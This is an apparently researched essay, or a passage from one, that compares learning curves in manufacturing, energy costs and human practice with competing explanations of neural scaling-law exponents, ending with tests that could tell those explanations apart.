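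The 42% for batteries and the 7% for solar modules measure different things. The battery figure covers any saving that follows from a supplier's own production experience, which can include better equipment and supply chains. The solar figure covers only routine, incremental improvements. The battery estimate is also sensitive to details of the analysis. In an earlier version, from January 2025, learning accounted for 35.5% of the decline and industry-wide technology for 39.9%, the reverse of their order in the later version.

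### Coal power and the price of fuel

The cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57% by 2006. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* breaks down both changes in much the same way as the solar study. In the table, a negative share means the variable moved the cost in the opposite direction to the overall change.

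| Variable | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency (share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity) | 55% | 1% |
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 26% | −5% |
| Plant construction cost | 12% | 88% |
| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
| Coal transport | 3% | −16% |
| Price of coal | −2% | −5% |
| Energy content of coal | −4% | 14% |
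| Interest rates | −1% | 13% |

The thermal efficiency of steam power plants rose from less than 3% in the earliest plants to about 33% around 1960, then stopped improving. Current steam cycles have a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce actual efficiency to about 70% of that limit. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%, so another improvement close to the earlier tenfold one is impossible.

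Construction costs fell until about 1970 and then doubled by 1987. Builders had to add pollution controls, including sulphur scrubbers, which raised the cost of a plant by about 15%, and cooling towers, which raised it by about 6%. Plants also took longer to build, and the average size of new generating units fell. Nobody has fully explained the rise, but it could have happened without builders forgetting anything, because a plant with pollution controls is a different product. Similarly, the cost of the Model T Ford followed Wright's law fairly closely until Ford replaced the car with better and more expensive ones.

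The price of coal had no long-term trend, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from a random walk. One likely reason is that traders would exploit any predictable rise or fall until it disappeared. The small shares in the table leave out large swings within each period, because they are based only on its first and last years. Between 1968 and 1978, coal prices alone raised the cost of electricity by 64%.

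A traded input like this can limit how far the total cost falls, and that limit changes with the input's price. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $80 is for equipment that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of output and $20 is for fuel. After ten doublings, equipment costs about $9 and fuel still costs $20. The drop in equipment cost has made the total less predictable, because a 10% rise in the price of fuel would have added 2% to the original cost but now adds about 7%.

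### How practice makes people faster

Individual practice has no counterpart to cheaper silicon or larger plants. Psychologists have mainly explained the improvement from practice by changes in memory. However, E. R. F. W. Crossman, who studied the cigar makers, thought that workers try various methods and gradually favour the quicker ones, which is close to Muth's search.

In Rosenbloom and Newell's chunking theory, a beginner at a task with ten lights and ten buttons responds to each light separately. With practice, the person recognises pairs of lights, then larger groups, and makes fewer decisions. Improvement slows because larger patterns recur less often. If every combination is equally likely, a particular pattern of two lights appears in one trial out of 4, a pattern of five in one out of 32, and a pattern of all ten in one out of 1,024.

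Chunking gives a power law only if larger patterns become rarer at a suitable rate, and the improvement it produces ends when the whole task is a single chunk. After 75,000 trials, each complete pattern of lights would have appeared about 73 times. People were still improving at that point, so the theory fits only if chunks form slowly or something else continues to improve.

The psychologist Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that, with practice, people stop calculating an answer and start remembering it. A child who first works out 8 + 7 by counting stores a memory of each attempt. When the problem comes up again, retrieval of every stored memory starts at the same time as counting, and whichever finishes first produces the answer. Response time is therefore the shortest of many random retrieval times, and its average can be derived in the same way as for Muth's search. If the share of retrievals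 that take less than t is proportional to t^γ for small t, the average response time falls as n^(−1/γ), where n is the number of stored memories.

Muth's factory and Logan's child improve in different ways, though the same equation describes both. The factory compares methods and discards the worse ones, while the child keeps every memory without comparing any. Logan's theory also requires the same problems to recur, since remembering 8 + 7 doesn't help with 9 + 4.

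A third possibility is that repetition strengthens a single connection in memory. If each repetition closes the same share of the remaining gap, the curve is exponential. In the psychologist John Anderson's version, each repetition adds strength that then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the time since. After n evenly spaced repetitions, the total strength is about 2√n. If response time is inversely proportional to strength, it halves whenever the number of repetitions quadruples, which is a power law. Strengthening can therefore produce either an exponential or a power law, depending on how memories fade. In Anderson's version, performance also gets worse when practice stops.

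The task itself can also limit learning. Lu and colleagues assume that people learn only from tasks above their current skill level, but not too far above it. In their model, skill levels off if the difficulty stays the same and rises further if the difficulty increases at a suitable pace. If it increases too fast, people give up. A plateau on a practice curve might therefore show that the task has become too easy, rather than that the person has reached a limit. This resembles Mishina's finding that the bomber factory learned mainly when it had to produce faster than ever before.

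### What could also work inside a training run

Some of these mechanisms need only a learner and repeated trials. Others depend on people who decide what to build and buy.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What ends the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, with or without linked parts | Trials and a way to tell better from worse | No better option left to find |
| Chunking | Patterns that recur, and a way to store them | The whole task becomes one chunk |
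| Stored instances | The same problems again | Retrieval reaches its minimum time, or the problems change |
| Strengthening | Repetition | The gap closes, or fading cancels the gains |
| Economies of scale | A firm with enough customers for a larger plant | Plants stop growing |
| Research | Researchers, money and a choice of problems | Funding or physical possibilities run out |
| Cheaper inputs | Suppliers and a market | Suppliers stop improving, or inputs become scarce |
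| Borrowed knowledge | Progress on similar problems elsewhere | Other industries have nothing more to offer |

A training run provides repeated trials, recurring patterns in the data and a loss for telling better results from worse. The first four mechanisms could therefore have counterparts within it, but blind search is a poor candidate. If changing one parameter affected a thousand others, and γ were 1, the formula from McNerney and colleagues would give an exponent of about 0.001. Doubling the number of trials would then cut the loss by only 0.07%. Training avoids this problem because the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each parameter instead of trying random changes.

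The last four mechanisms operate between training runs, when a company hires researchers, orders more chips and adopts other people's methods. They can make the next run larger, cheaper or better designed, but they can't explain why loss falls during a run whose design and budget stay fixed. The part of the solar curve that came from bigger factories and cheaper silicon is therefore more relevant to the price of computing power than to the slope of a scaling law.

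## What makes the error of AI models fall with scale

Researchers still disagree about what sets the slope of a scaling law. Most theories attribute it mainly to the data. They hold that text contains a few common patterns and many rare ones, and that each improvement depends on learning rarer or finer patterns than the last. A newer theory attributes the slope mainly to the network and implies that it would be about the same whatever text the model learns from. An aircraft factory also meets common and rare problems but has no neural network, so its learning curve is more useful for forecasting AI if the slope comes mainly from the data.

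These theories concern the loss above the floor, so the exponents to compare them with come from fits that include a floor. Those exponents are 0.34 to 0.35 for model size and 0.28 to 0.37 for training data.

### Cases the model has not met yet

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law of the amount of data. His learner only memorises, so if its task is to sort words into categories, it correctly sorts every word it has seen and fails on every new one. Its error is therefore the probability that the next word is new.

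Number the cases from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that case k turns up with probability

p_k = c·k^(−(1+β))

where β is greater than zero and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The error after D examples follows in three steps.

1. The probability that all D examples miss case k is (1 − p_k)^D, or about e^(−D·p_k). This is close to 0 for cases much commoner than one in D, and close to 1 for cases much rarer than that.
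2. The boundary lies near the case K whose probability is 1/D. Solving c·K^(−(1+β)) = 1/D gives K = (cD)^(1/(1+β)).
3. The learner fails when the next example belongs to a case beyond K. The total probability of those cases is about ∫ c·k^(−(1+β)) dk from K to infinity, which equals (c/β)·K^(−β). Since K grows as D^(1/(1+β)), the error falls as D^(−β/(1+β)).

Treating the boundary as sharp is a simplification, but the full sum over all cases has the same exponent. It gives these error rates:

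| Examples seen | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | 1,000 equally likely cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 0.69% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94% | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| Exponent | 1/3 | 1/2 | None: the fall is exponential |

With β = 0.5, a million examples cover roughly the 5,000 most common cases, and the learner still fails almost once in a hundred tries. With 1,000 equally likely cases, the error falls as e^(−D/1,000), because no case is rare enough to stay unseen for long. The power law comes from adding up many exponentials with very different rates, as in the gamma calculation for practice curves.

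A power law in the error doesn't prove that there is one in the data. Hutter showed that the error still falls roughly as 1/D when the probabilities fall exponentially with k. In his model, though, an exponent well below 1 does point to a long tail of rare cases. He noted that a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data should have an exponent of 1/2 or 1, and conjectured that the smaller exponents seen in practice require data too complex for any finite model to capture fully.

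### From memorised cases to skills

A language model does more than memorise, so Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced Hutter's cases with indivisible facts and skills, which they call quanta. Adding two numbers might be one quantum, and recalling a particular fact another. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law. In the basic version, predicting any one token depends on at most one quantum.

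If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples instead of one, the boundary between learned and unlearned quanta moves, but the data exponent is still β/(1+β). The model also gives an exponent for network size. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters holds a number of quanta proportional to N, and the loss from the quanta it lacks falls as N^(−β).

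The size exponent should therefore always be larger than the data exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value was 0.37, with a standard error of only 0.02.

The quantization model can explain how loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, because the loss is an average over many small jumps. But when Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens, the predictions usually improved at several model sizes rather than one. Most tokens seem to depend on several quanta, which the basic version of the model rules out.

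It is also hard to know what to count. The frequencies of individual words fall roughly as 1/k, which would put β near zero, and then the loss would hardly fall at all. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, avoids having to list skills. He had described a random process equivalent to Hutter's model some years before Hutter did, and he has since proved a chain of theorems that apply much more widely:

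- A power law in how often each item occurs (Zipf's law) implies that the number of different items grows as a power of the length of the text (Heaps' law).
- Under further assumptions, the growing number of items implies that the total information in a text has a part that also grows as a power of its length (Hilberg's hypothesis).
- That part is what a model can still learn from more text, and it implies a scaling law.

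Researchers have used text-compression methods on large collections in several languages to estimate the power in Hilberg's hypothesis at about 0.8. In the quantization model, this corresponds to β = 0.25, which predicts exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. Dębowski compared these predictions with the much lower values of Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no floor. Fits with a floor give exponents closer to the predictions, though all are higher. This comparison is a stricter test than choosing β to match the curve, because the 0.8 came from text and not from any model's loss.

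### The dimension of the data

Even when a model has seen every kind of case, including the rare ones, returns can diminish because it distinguishes them too coarsely. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but far fewer properties, such as pose and lighting, may account for most of the differences between such photographs. Mathematicians call the set of realistic inputs a manifold, and the number of independent directions in it is its dimension, d.

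Imagine that the network cuts this space into small cubes with sides of length s, and fits a simple function inside each. Filling the space takes s^(−d) cubes, so with N parameters the side is about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a sloping plane in each cube, as common network designs effectively do, its error within the cube is proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of that error, s⁴, which gives

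loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

With 12 dimensions, the exponent is 1/3. Halving the side of every cube then takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. A high dimension also makes the power law hold over a wider range of model sizes, because even a small gain in resolution requires a much larger model. Sharma and Kaplan mention that the data might be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. The loss would then follow one power law until the model had resolved the wide directions, after which further progress would depend on the thin ones.

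For language models, the size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues' work implied about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT model. They point out that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure is easier to fit. For example, if the answer is a sum of parts that each depend on a few directions, only the part with the most directions matters. The measurement therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but the theory predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/90, or 0.044. An exponent of 0.34, from a fit with a floor, would widen the gap because it implies only 12 dimensions.

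### The spectrum of the data

A related approach ranks patterns by how much of the variation in the data they account for. In a collection of photographs, overall brightness might come near the top and fine texture near the bottom. The list of these contributions is called the spectrum. If the kth contribution is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a model with N features learns the N largest patterns, then the patterns it misses add up to

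loss above the floor ∝ N^(−a)

This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with size of contribution in place of frequency, but the data exponent is different. In Maloney, Roberts and Sully's *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the power-law part of the spectrum ends at the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, so the same exponent a applies to both. The two exponents match because each example here carries information about many patterns, whereas each of Hutter's examples reveals a single case. The smaller quantity also limits the benefit of increasing the larger, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that growing a model or its data alone brings diminishing returns.

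Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that for very wide networks the geometric result also follows from a spectrum, so the two approaches partly describe the same thing. They distinguish this from another kind of scaling, in which more data or more parameters only average out random variation, and the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 whatever the data look like. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls exponents of 1 "trivial" for this reason, and finds them for whichever resource isn't the bottleneck. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out what happens to a power-law spectrum when it passes through random nonlinear features, a step towards real networks.

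### How percolation joins rare cases and geometry

None of this explains why data should contain power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes an answer based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed connections join up. Physicists use this theory to study problems such as how fluid seeps through porous rock.

Brill represents every possible input as a point on a grid and joins two neighbouring points if the same skill handles both. Brill assumes that the joins are random, because the format of raw data has no particular relation to its meaning. When there are few joins, the points form many separate clusters. Once the number of joins passes a sharp threshold, one connected cluster spreads across the whole grid.

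Near the threshold, the sizes of the islands follow a power law. Each island then acts as one of Michaud and colleagues' quanta, and large islands appear often in the data. Well above the threshold, a single mass contains most of the data, so the error depends on how finely the model can divide that mass, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Even near the threshold, each island has its own geometry, with a dimension of 4. The slower of the two processes, finding new islands or mapping known ones, sets the overall exponent.

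For grids with six or more dimensions, Brill calculates that the kth largest island has a size proportional to k^(−2), which gives β = 1 and a data exponent of 1/2. This result depends heavily on ranking islands by the share of points that lie in islands of at least a given size. If each island were counted once instead, size would fall only as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the rare-case formula to apply.

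The predicted data exponent of 1/2 is also well above the measured 0.28 to 0.37. Brill concludes that language models could still learn more efficiently from their data, but the gap could equally mean that the theory is wrong. The theory also doesn't require real data to lie near the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose to work on data near it because data far below it can only be memorised and data far above it are very hard to learn.

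### Three exponents set by the network

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view. They argue that today's language models share fixed exponents, and that differences in the data mostly change the coefficients in front. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the number of steps times the step size. The width m is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally, the depth ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the floor.

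The training-time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If token i has score y_i, its probability is e^(y_i) divided by the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens. A model has to push its scores far apart to put nearly all the probability on one token. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that ranks the tokens correctly but whose scores are still too close together. Let s be the spread of the scores.

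1. Most of the remaining loss comes from near ties between the two best tokens. Softmax separates them clearly only if their gap, measured in units of s, is well above 1/s. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of unclear cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
2. The slope of 1/s is −1/s². Training changes s at a speed proportional to the slope, so ds/dτ ∝ 1/s².
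3. Integrating gives s³ ∝ τ, so the spread grows as τ^(1/3).
4. The loss, being proportional to 1/s, falls as τ^(−1/3).

Doubling the spread halves this part of the loss but takes eight times as long, so the exponent for training time is 1/3. When a model reads each text only once, as is usual, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the exponent for data is also about 1/3.

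The result doesn't require a power law in the data, but it holds only over a middle stretch of training. If the right probabilities are fairly even, softmax is almost linear and the loss falls exponentially. The loss also falls faster once the scores are nearly as far apart as they need to be.

The reasoning about near ties comes from a later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026). The team had first attributed the bottleneck to the softmax at the model's output. They now think the more likely cause is attention, which uses softmax to select which earlier tokens to draw on, because its scores kept spreading late in training after those at the output had stopped. The predicted exponent is 1/3 in both cases, so the team could not have identified the responsible softmax from the loss curve. A separate team, Kühn, Thelge and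 Rosenow, has derived the exponent more rigorously for a single softmax.

The width term arises because a language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so the model lets the directions for tokens and concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the known geometric result that when far more than m directions share the space as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. For 50,000 directions, it is about 0.001 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 with 2,000. The error from confusing two concepts grows with their squared overlap, so this part of the loss falls as 1/m.

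Under some conditions, the data still affect how fast the loss falls. If the model represents only the m most common features, the loss falls as m^(−β), as in the quantization model. Even with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues found in a small artificial model that the exponent was about 1 or 2β, whichever was larger, so a β above 0.5 would raise it. They expect β to stay below 0.5 for language, because it is near zero for token frequencies.

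Each layer of a language model adds a small correction to the output of the layer before. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) attributes the depth term to averaging across these layers. It argues that in a model with ℓ layers, most do much the same job, each with an independent error of size 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so together they come to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of this total, so the depth term falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead traced a smooth process, in smaller steps as layers were added, each would have an error of 1/ℓ² and the term would fall as 1/ℓ³. A fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' models gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could give the same exponent.

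Combining the terms gives the usual scaling laws. A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so doubling both width and depth multiplies its size by eight and halves the width and depth terms. The size exponent is therefore 1/3, provided that width and depth grow in proportion. Multiplying the data by eight halves the training term. Computing power is proportional to size times data, so halving the whole loss above the floor takes 64 times as much computing power, which is an exponent of 1/6. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an exponent of about 0.15.

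### Where the explanations conflict

An exponent of 1/3 can come from rare cases with β = 0.5, from data with dimension d = 12, or from softmax with no power law in the data at all. Finding a value near 1/3 therefore does little to show which explanation is right. It slightly favours Liu and Gore's softmax explanation, because their derivation has nothing to adjust, whereas β and d could have taken other values. But they knew the measured exponents before they looked for an explanation, and the papers behind all three terms come largely from one group.

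The explanations differ much more over what would happen if developers changed the training data or the network design. If the same network were trained on text with fewer rare cases, the rare-case theory implies that the exponent would be higher, whereas Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change. Sharma and Kaplan expect different network designs to have similar exponents as long as they find the same manifold in the data. But Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, thinks new designs could at best raise the computing-power exponent from 1/6 to 1/2, so that halving the loss would take 4 times as much computing power instead of 64.

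The explanations also differ on what happens when new text runs out. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of text, so a developer could keep lowering the loss by repeating text that is good and varied enough. Hutter's memorising learner gains nothing from reading the same text again. In Michaud and colleagues' model, repetition helps only with skills for which the text already contains enough examples.

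Both views may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and softmax is nearly linear, so the data could set the exponent. Liu and Gore note that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches early training, and that the curve later steepens to about 1/3. If so, a forecaster who measured only the early stage would underestimate later progress.

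### Which mechanisms could also work in a factory or a person

| Mechanism | Exponent | Counterpart in a factory or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases or skills | β/(1+β) for data, β for size | Faults or problems that seldom come up |
| Dimension of the data | 4/d for size | A production process with many settings to tune |
| Spectrum of the data | a for size or data | Engineers who deal with the largest costs first |
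| Softmax | 1/3 for training time | None |
| Superposition | 1 for width | None in a factory; perhaps overlapping memories in a brain |
| Averaging across layers | 1 for depth | Pooling independent estimates, though a factory doesn't build aircraft that way |

Rare cases offer the closest parallel with manufacturing. Suppose that an aircraft factory solves each kind of problem the first time it comes up, that every new kind adds the same number of extra hours, and that the problem frequencies have β = 0.5. The extra hours would then fall by 21% with each doubling of output, almost the same as Wright's 20%. But a forecaster could easily get this match by choosing β, so they would need records of how often each problem occurred before relying on it.

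The same formula fails for one well-known practice curve. In a task with ten lights and ten buttons, the 1,023 possible patterns of lit lights were about equally likely, so the share a person hadn't yet seen would fall exponentially, dropping below 1% after about 5,000 trials. People kept improving long after that. Meeting new patterns can't explain these later gains, although meeting new smaller patterns within them might, if the smaller patterns' frequencies differ enough.

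A similar geometric argument applies to Muth's random search for cheaper methods. If a process has d settings, and cost rises with the square of the distance from the best combination, the excess cost falls as the number of trials to the power −2/d. More settings slow progress, just as more dimensions do for a network. But the settings of a riveting machine are unrelated to the dimensions of English, so the factory's exponent would not help predict the model's.

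Superposition and averaging across layers also describe what happens when someone builds a larger network. A person who practises a task keeps the same brain, so a practice curve has nothing that corresponds to width or depth, even if human memories overlap. If Liu and Gore are right, the aircraft and practice records contain no information about language models' exponents, and a forecaster would learn more from experiments that change the network.

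## Testing candidate mechanisms with evidence other than the curve

Suppose that a learning curve falls as a power law with an exponent of 1/3. Novikov shows that any of three causes could produce it:

- Differences among learners. Each learner improves exponentially, but their rates vary according to a gamma distribution with a shape of 1/3.
- A heavy tail of rare situations. The kth most common situation has a probability proportional to k^(−1.5), and the learner masters each one the first time it comes up.
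- A power-law spectrum. The error is a sum of parts that each shrink exponentially, and both the size and the speed of the kth part are proportional to k^(−1.5).

A longer record wouldn't help to choose between them, because the three curves differ mainly at the start and later become parallel straight lines on log-log axes. Novikov concludes that nobody can work out a learner's internal structure from its learning curve alone.

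A curve can still rule out some explanations. Novikov proves that in his model a learner who never forgets can't get worse while conditions stay the same. So when the hours per B-17 rose by 39% in late 1944, either the factory had lost some of its skill or its conditions had changed, but the curve doesn't show which.

### A common formula and a common cause

Novikov also argues that learning in natural and artificial systems shares a formal basis. In his model, experience is the set of situations a learner already knows how to handle, and the level of learning is the probability that the next situation belongs to that set. The learner can be a person, a factory or a neural network. Research on debugging, assembly and repair work led to the same formula for the exponent, β/(1+β), as research on neural networks, and Novikov takes this as confirmation that the regularities are general.

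His two conclusions are consistent if "common" refers only to the mathematics. People who add up the same series get the same exponent, so the agreement shows that both groups of researchers made similar assumptions, but not that factories and networks satisfy them. A model flexible enough to produce exponentials, S-curves and power laws also gains little support from the appearance of any one of them.

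Novikov's further claim that a curve's shape mainly reflects the learner's environment is harder to accept. If differences among learners can produce the same curve as rare situations, the shape can't identify the environment either. His own model includes a case in which all situations are equally common, but new ones become harder to master as fewer remain. If the chance of mastering one falls with the cube of the share still unmastered, that share eventually falls as a power law with an exponent of 1/3. This power law comes entirely from the learner, since the environment is uniform.

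Novikov says his claim about the environment can be tested. Testing it requires evidence from outside the curve, and the three main ways to get that evidence are to predict the exponent from a separate measurement, to change the supposed cause, and to look inside the learner while it improves.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) used two properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls with training data: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer stretch of preceding text helps to predict the next token.

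The proposed mechanism is that more data lets a model use context from further back in the text. A name at the start of a story slightly changes the odds of a word fifty tokens later, but in a small sample, coincidences hide the connection. The exponent follows from this in four steps.

1. The correlation between tokens that are n apart falls as n^(−c).
2. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√D. A model can detect only stronger ones, so the longest distance it can use grows as D^(1/(2c)).
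3. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next one approaches its floor as n^(−h).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss comes from what lies beyond it. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives

loss above the floor ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured c and h in two collections of text and calculated the exponent without adjusting anything to fit the learning curves.

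| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Wikipedia articles |
| Correlation exponent, c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Uncertainty exponent, h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the data should extend the usable context by about 48% and cut the loss above the floor by 12%. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their margins of error for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and for all 8 on the WikiText curve.

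The theory also predicts a family of curves, one for each number n of previous tokens the model can see. Loss falls differently when the model sees 5 tokens than when it sees 50. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^h and dividing the amount of data by n^(2c) should make the curves coincide, and they mostly did. The match usually became visibly worse when the researchers moved c outside its margin of error, although the LLaMA-style model matched best with a lower value of c. This test is more demanding than matching one slope because the same h and c have to align many curves.

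The measurement of h is not fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about the next token from the losses of trained language models. There are far too many possible passages to count how often each token follows each of them. Several kinds of model gave consistent results, including one that only counts sequences of tokens, so h is unlikely to depend on the network. The two texts also don't show clearly that the exponent changes with the data, because their predicted exponents differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028.

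The test covers distances of only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies the learning curve should bend once there is enough data to use longer contexts. That prediction is well worth checking because developers now train on trillions of tokens.

Liu and colleagues object that the analysis ignores the irreducible loss. The formula describes only the loss above that level, but the plots use the total loss. Subtracting the irreducible loss would probably raise both h and the slope of the learning curve, so the two might still agree, at a higher value. Someone would have to repeat both measurements to find out.

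### Training on data without power laws

If power laws in the data cause the power law in the loss, removing them should change the curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, removed them completely. They joined random pairs of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, giving each point about 13 neighbours. A small two-layer language model then had to predict each next step of a random walk along these links. The walk visits all the points about equally often and is equally likely to move to any neighbour, and correlations between its steps fade exponentially.

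The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.75 for training data and 1.03 for model size. The power law's squared error was smaller than an exponential's, by a factor of about 24 for data and 7 for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried a network with a power law built in, where a few points have very many links. The results were similar, though the power law for model size fitted slightly worse.

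A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require power laws in the data. This contradicts the strongest version of the data theories, but it is less surprising than it seems. Hutter's memorising learner needs to see a case only once, whereas a model of a random walk has to estimate probabilities. Even simply counting the steps would give an error that falls as 1/D, because more observations average out chance variation. The exponent of 0.75, instead of 1, still needs explaining. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop inside the network as it trains, but they haven't tested this.

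An exponent of 0.75 is also far from what researchers find for language. To connect the two cases, Barkeshli and colleagues made artificial texts of increasing complexity. The simplest came from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before, and others came from small language models with one or two layers. The team then trained new two-layer models on each text and on real web pages.

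| Training data | Estimated floor | Data exponent | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Not compared | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The network design was the same throughout, so the data must account for most of the change, especially the halving of the size exponent. This seems to count against Liu and Gore's view that the network determines the exponents. But the softmax part of their theory applies only when a few next tokens are much more likely than the rest. A floor of 5.40 is equivalent to choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens, compared with about 24 for a floor of 3.18. Making the text simpler also made it less predictable, so that part of the theory may not apply to the simplest texts.

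The last three rows are too close together to rank with confidence. The exponents in the table are averages, and for web pages the individual fits had a standard deviation of 0.09 for the data exponent and 0.13 for the size exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on web pages with larger batches, a longer context and a different rule for setting initial values and learning rates, the data exponent was 0.51 and the size exponent was 0.35. The training method can therefore matter as much as a moderate change in the data. They also found that the exponents depended on the range of points they fitted.

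### Looking inside a model during training

If Liu and Gore's account is correct, the spread of the softmax scores inside a model should grow as the cube root of training time while the loss falls, and researchers can measure that spread.

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu and colleagues looked for this growth in Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers have published copies saved at many stages of training. They first checked two conditions that the theory requires. Many of the later attention heads, the parts of a model that select earlier tokens to draw on, did concentrate on a few tokens. The researchers also kept finding near ties between the two highest scores, however small a gap they looked at.

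The growth appeared in some attention heads, at close to the predicted rate, but not at the model's output. The loss also behaved as expected. Liu and Gore report training-time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models of different sizes.

A large language model has hundreds of attention heads whose scores grow at different rates, so some of those rates would probably be close to 1/3 by chance. Liu and colleagues strengthened the evidence with two experiments. In the first, they built a small artificial network with two softmax stages, one in the middle and one at the end, and varied how sharply peaked each one's output had to be. The loss followed the 1/3 law if either output had to be sharply peaked, and could fall much faster if neither did. One slow softmax anywhere in a network can therefore be enough to slow the training of the whole network.

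In their other experiment, they trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to copy the raw output scores of an already trained model of the same size, which bypassed the output softmax. If that softmax had been the only bottleneck, as the team originally thought, the loss should have fallen much faster. Instead, the later part of the loss curve still followed the 1/3 law, and the scores in some attention heads kept spreading. This ruled out the output softmax as the sole cause.

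The evidence for attention is still incomplete, because the experiment removed the output softmax but left attention unchanged. A direct test would replace the softmax in attention with another function, or limit how far its scores can spread, and check whether the exponent changes.

### An experiment that separates rare cases from softmax

We can use the same logic to distinguish two theories that currently make the same prediction. With β = 0.5, the rare-case and softmax theories both predict a data exponent of 1/3, so a match doesn't favor either one. With β = 1, the rare-case theory predicts 1/2, while the softmax theory still predicts 1/3.

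The difference would be easy to see with enough data. A hundredfold increase in data would reduce the loss above the floor to 22% of its starting value with an exponent of 1/3, and to 10% with an exponent of 1/2. Researchers could generate artificial text with chosen frequencies, which would also let them calculate the floor exactly and avoid the usual trade-off between fitting the floor and fitting the exponent.

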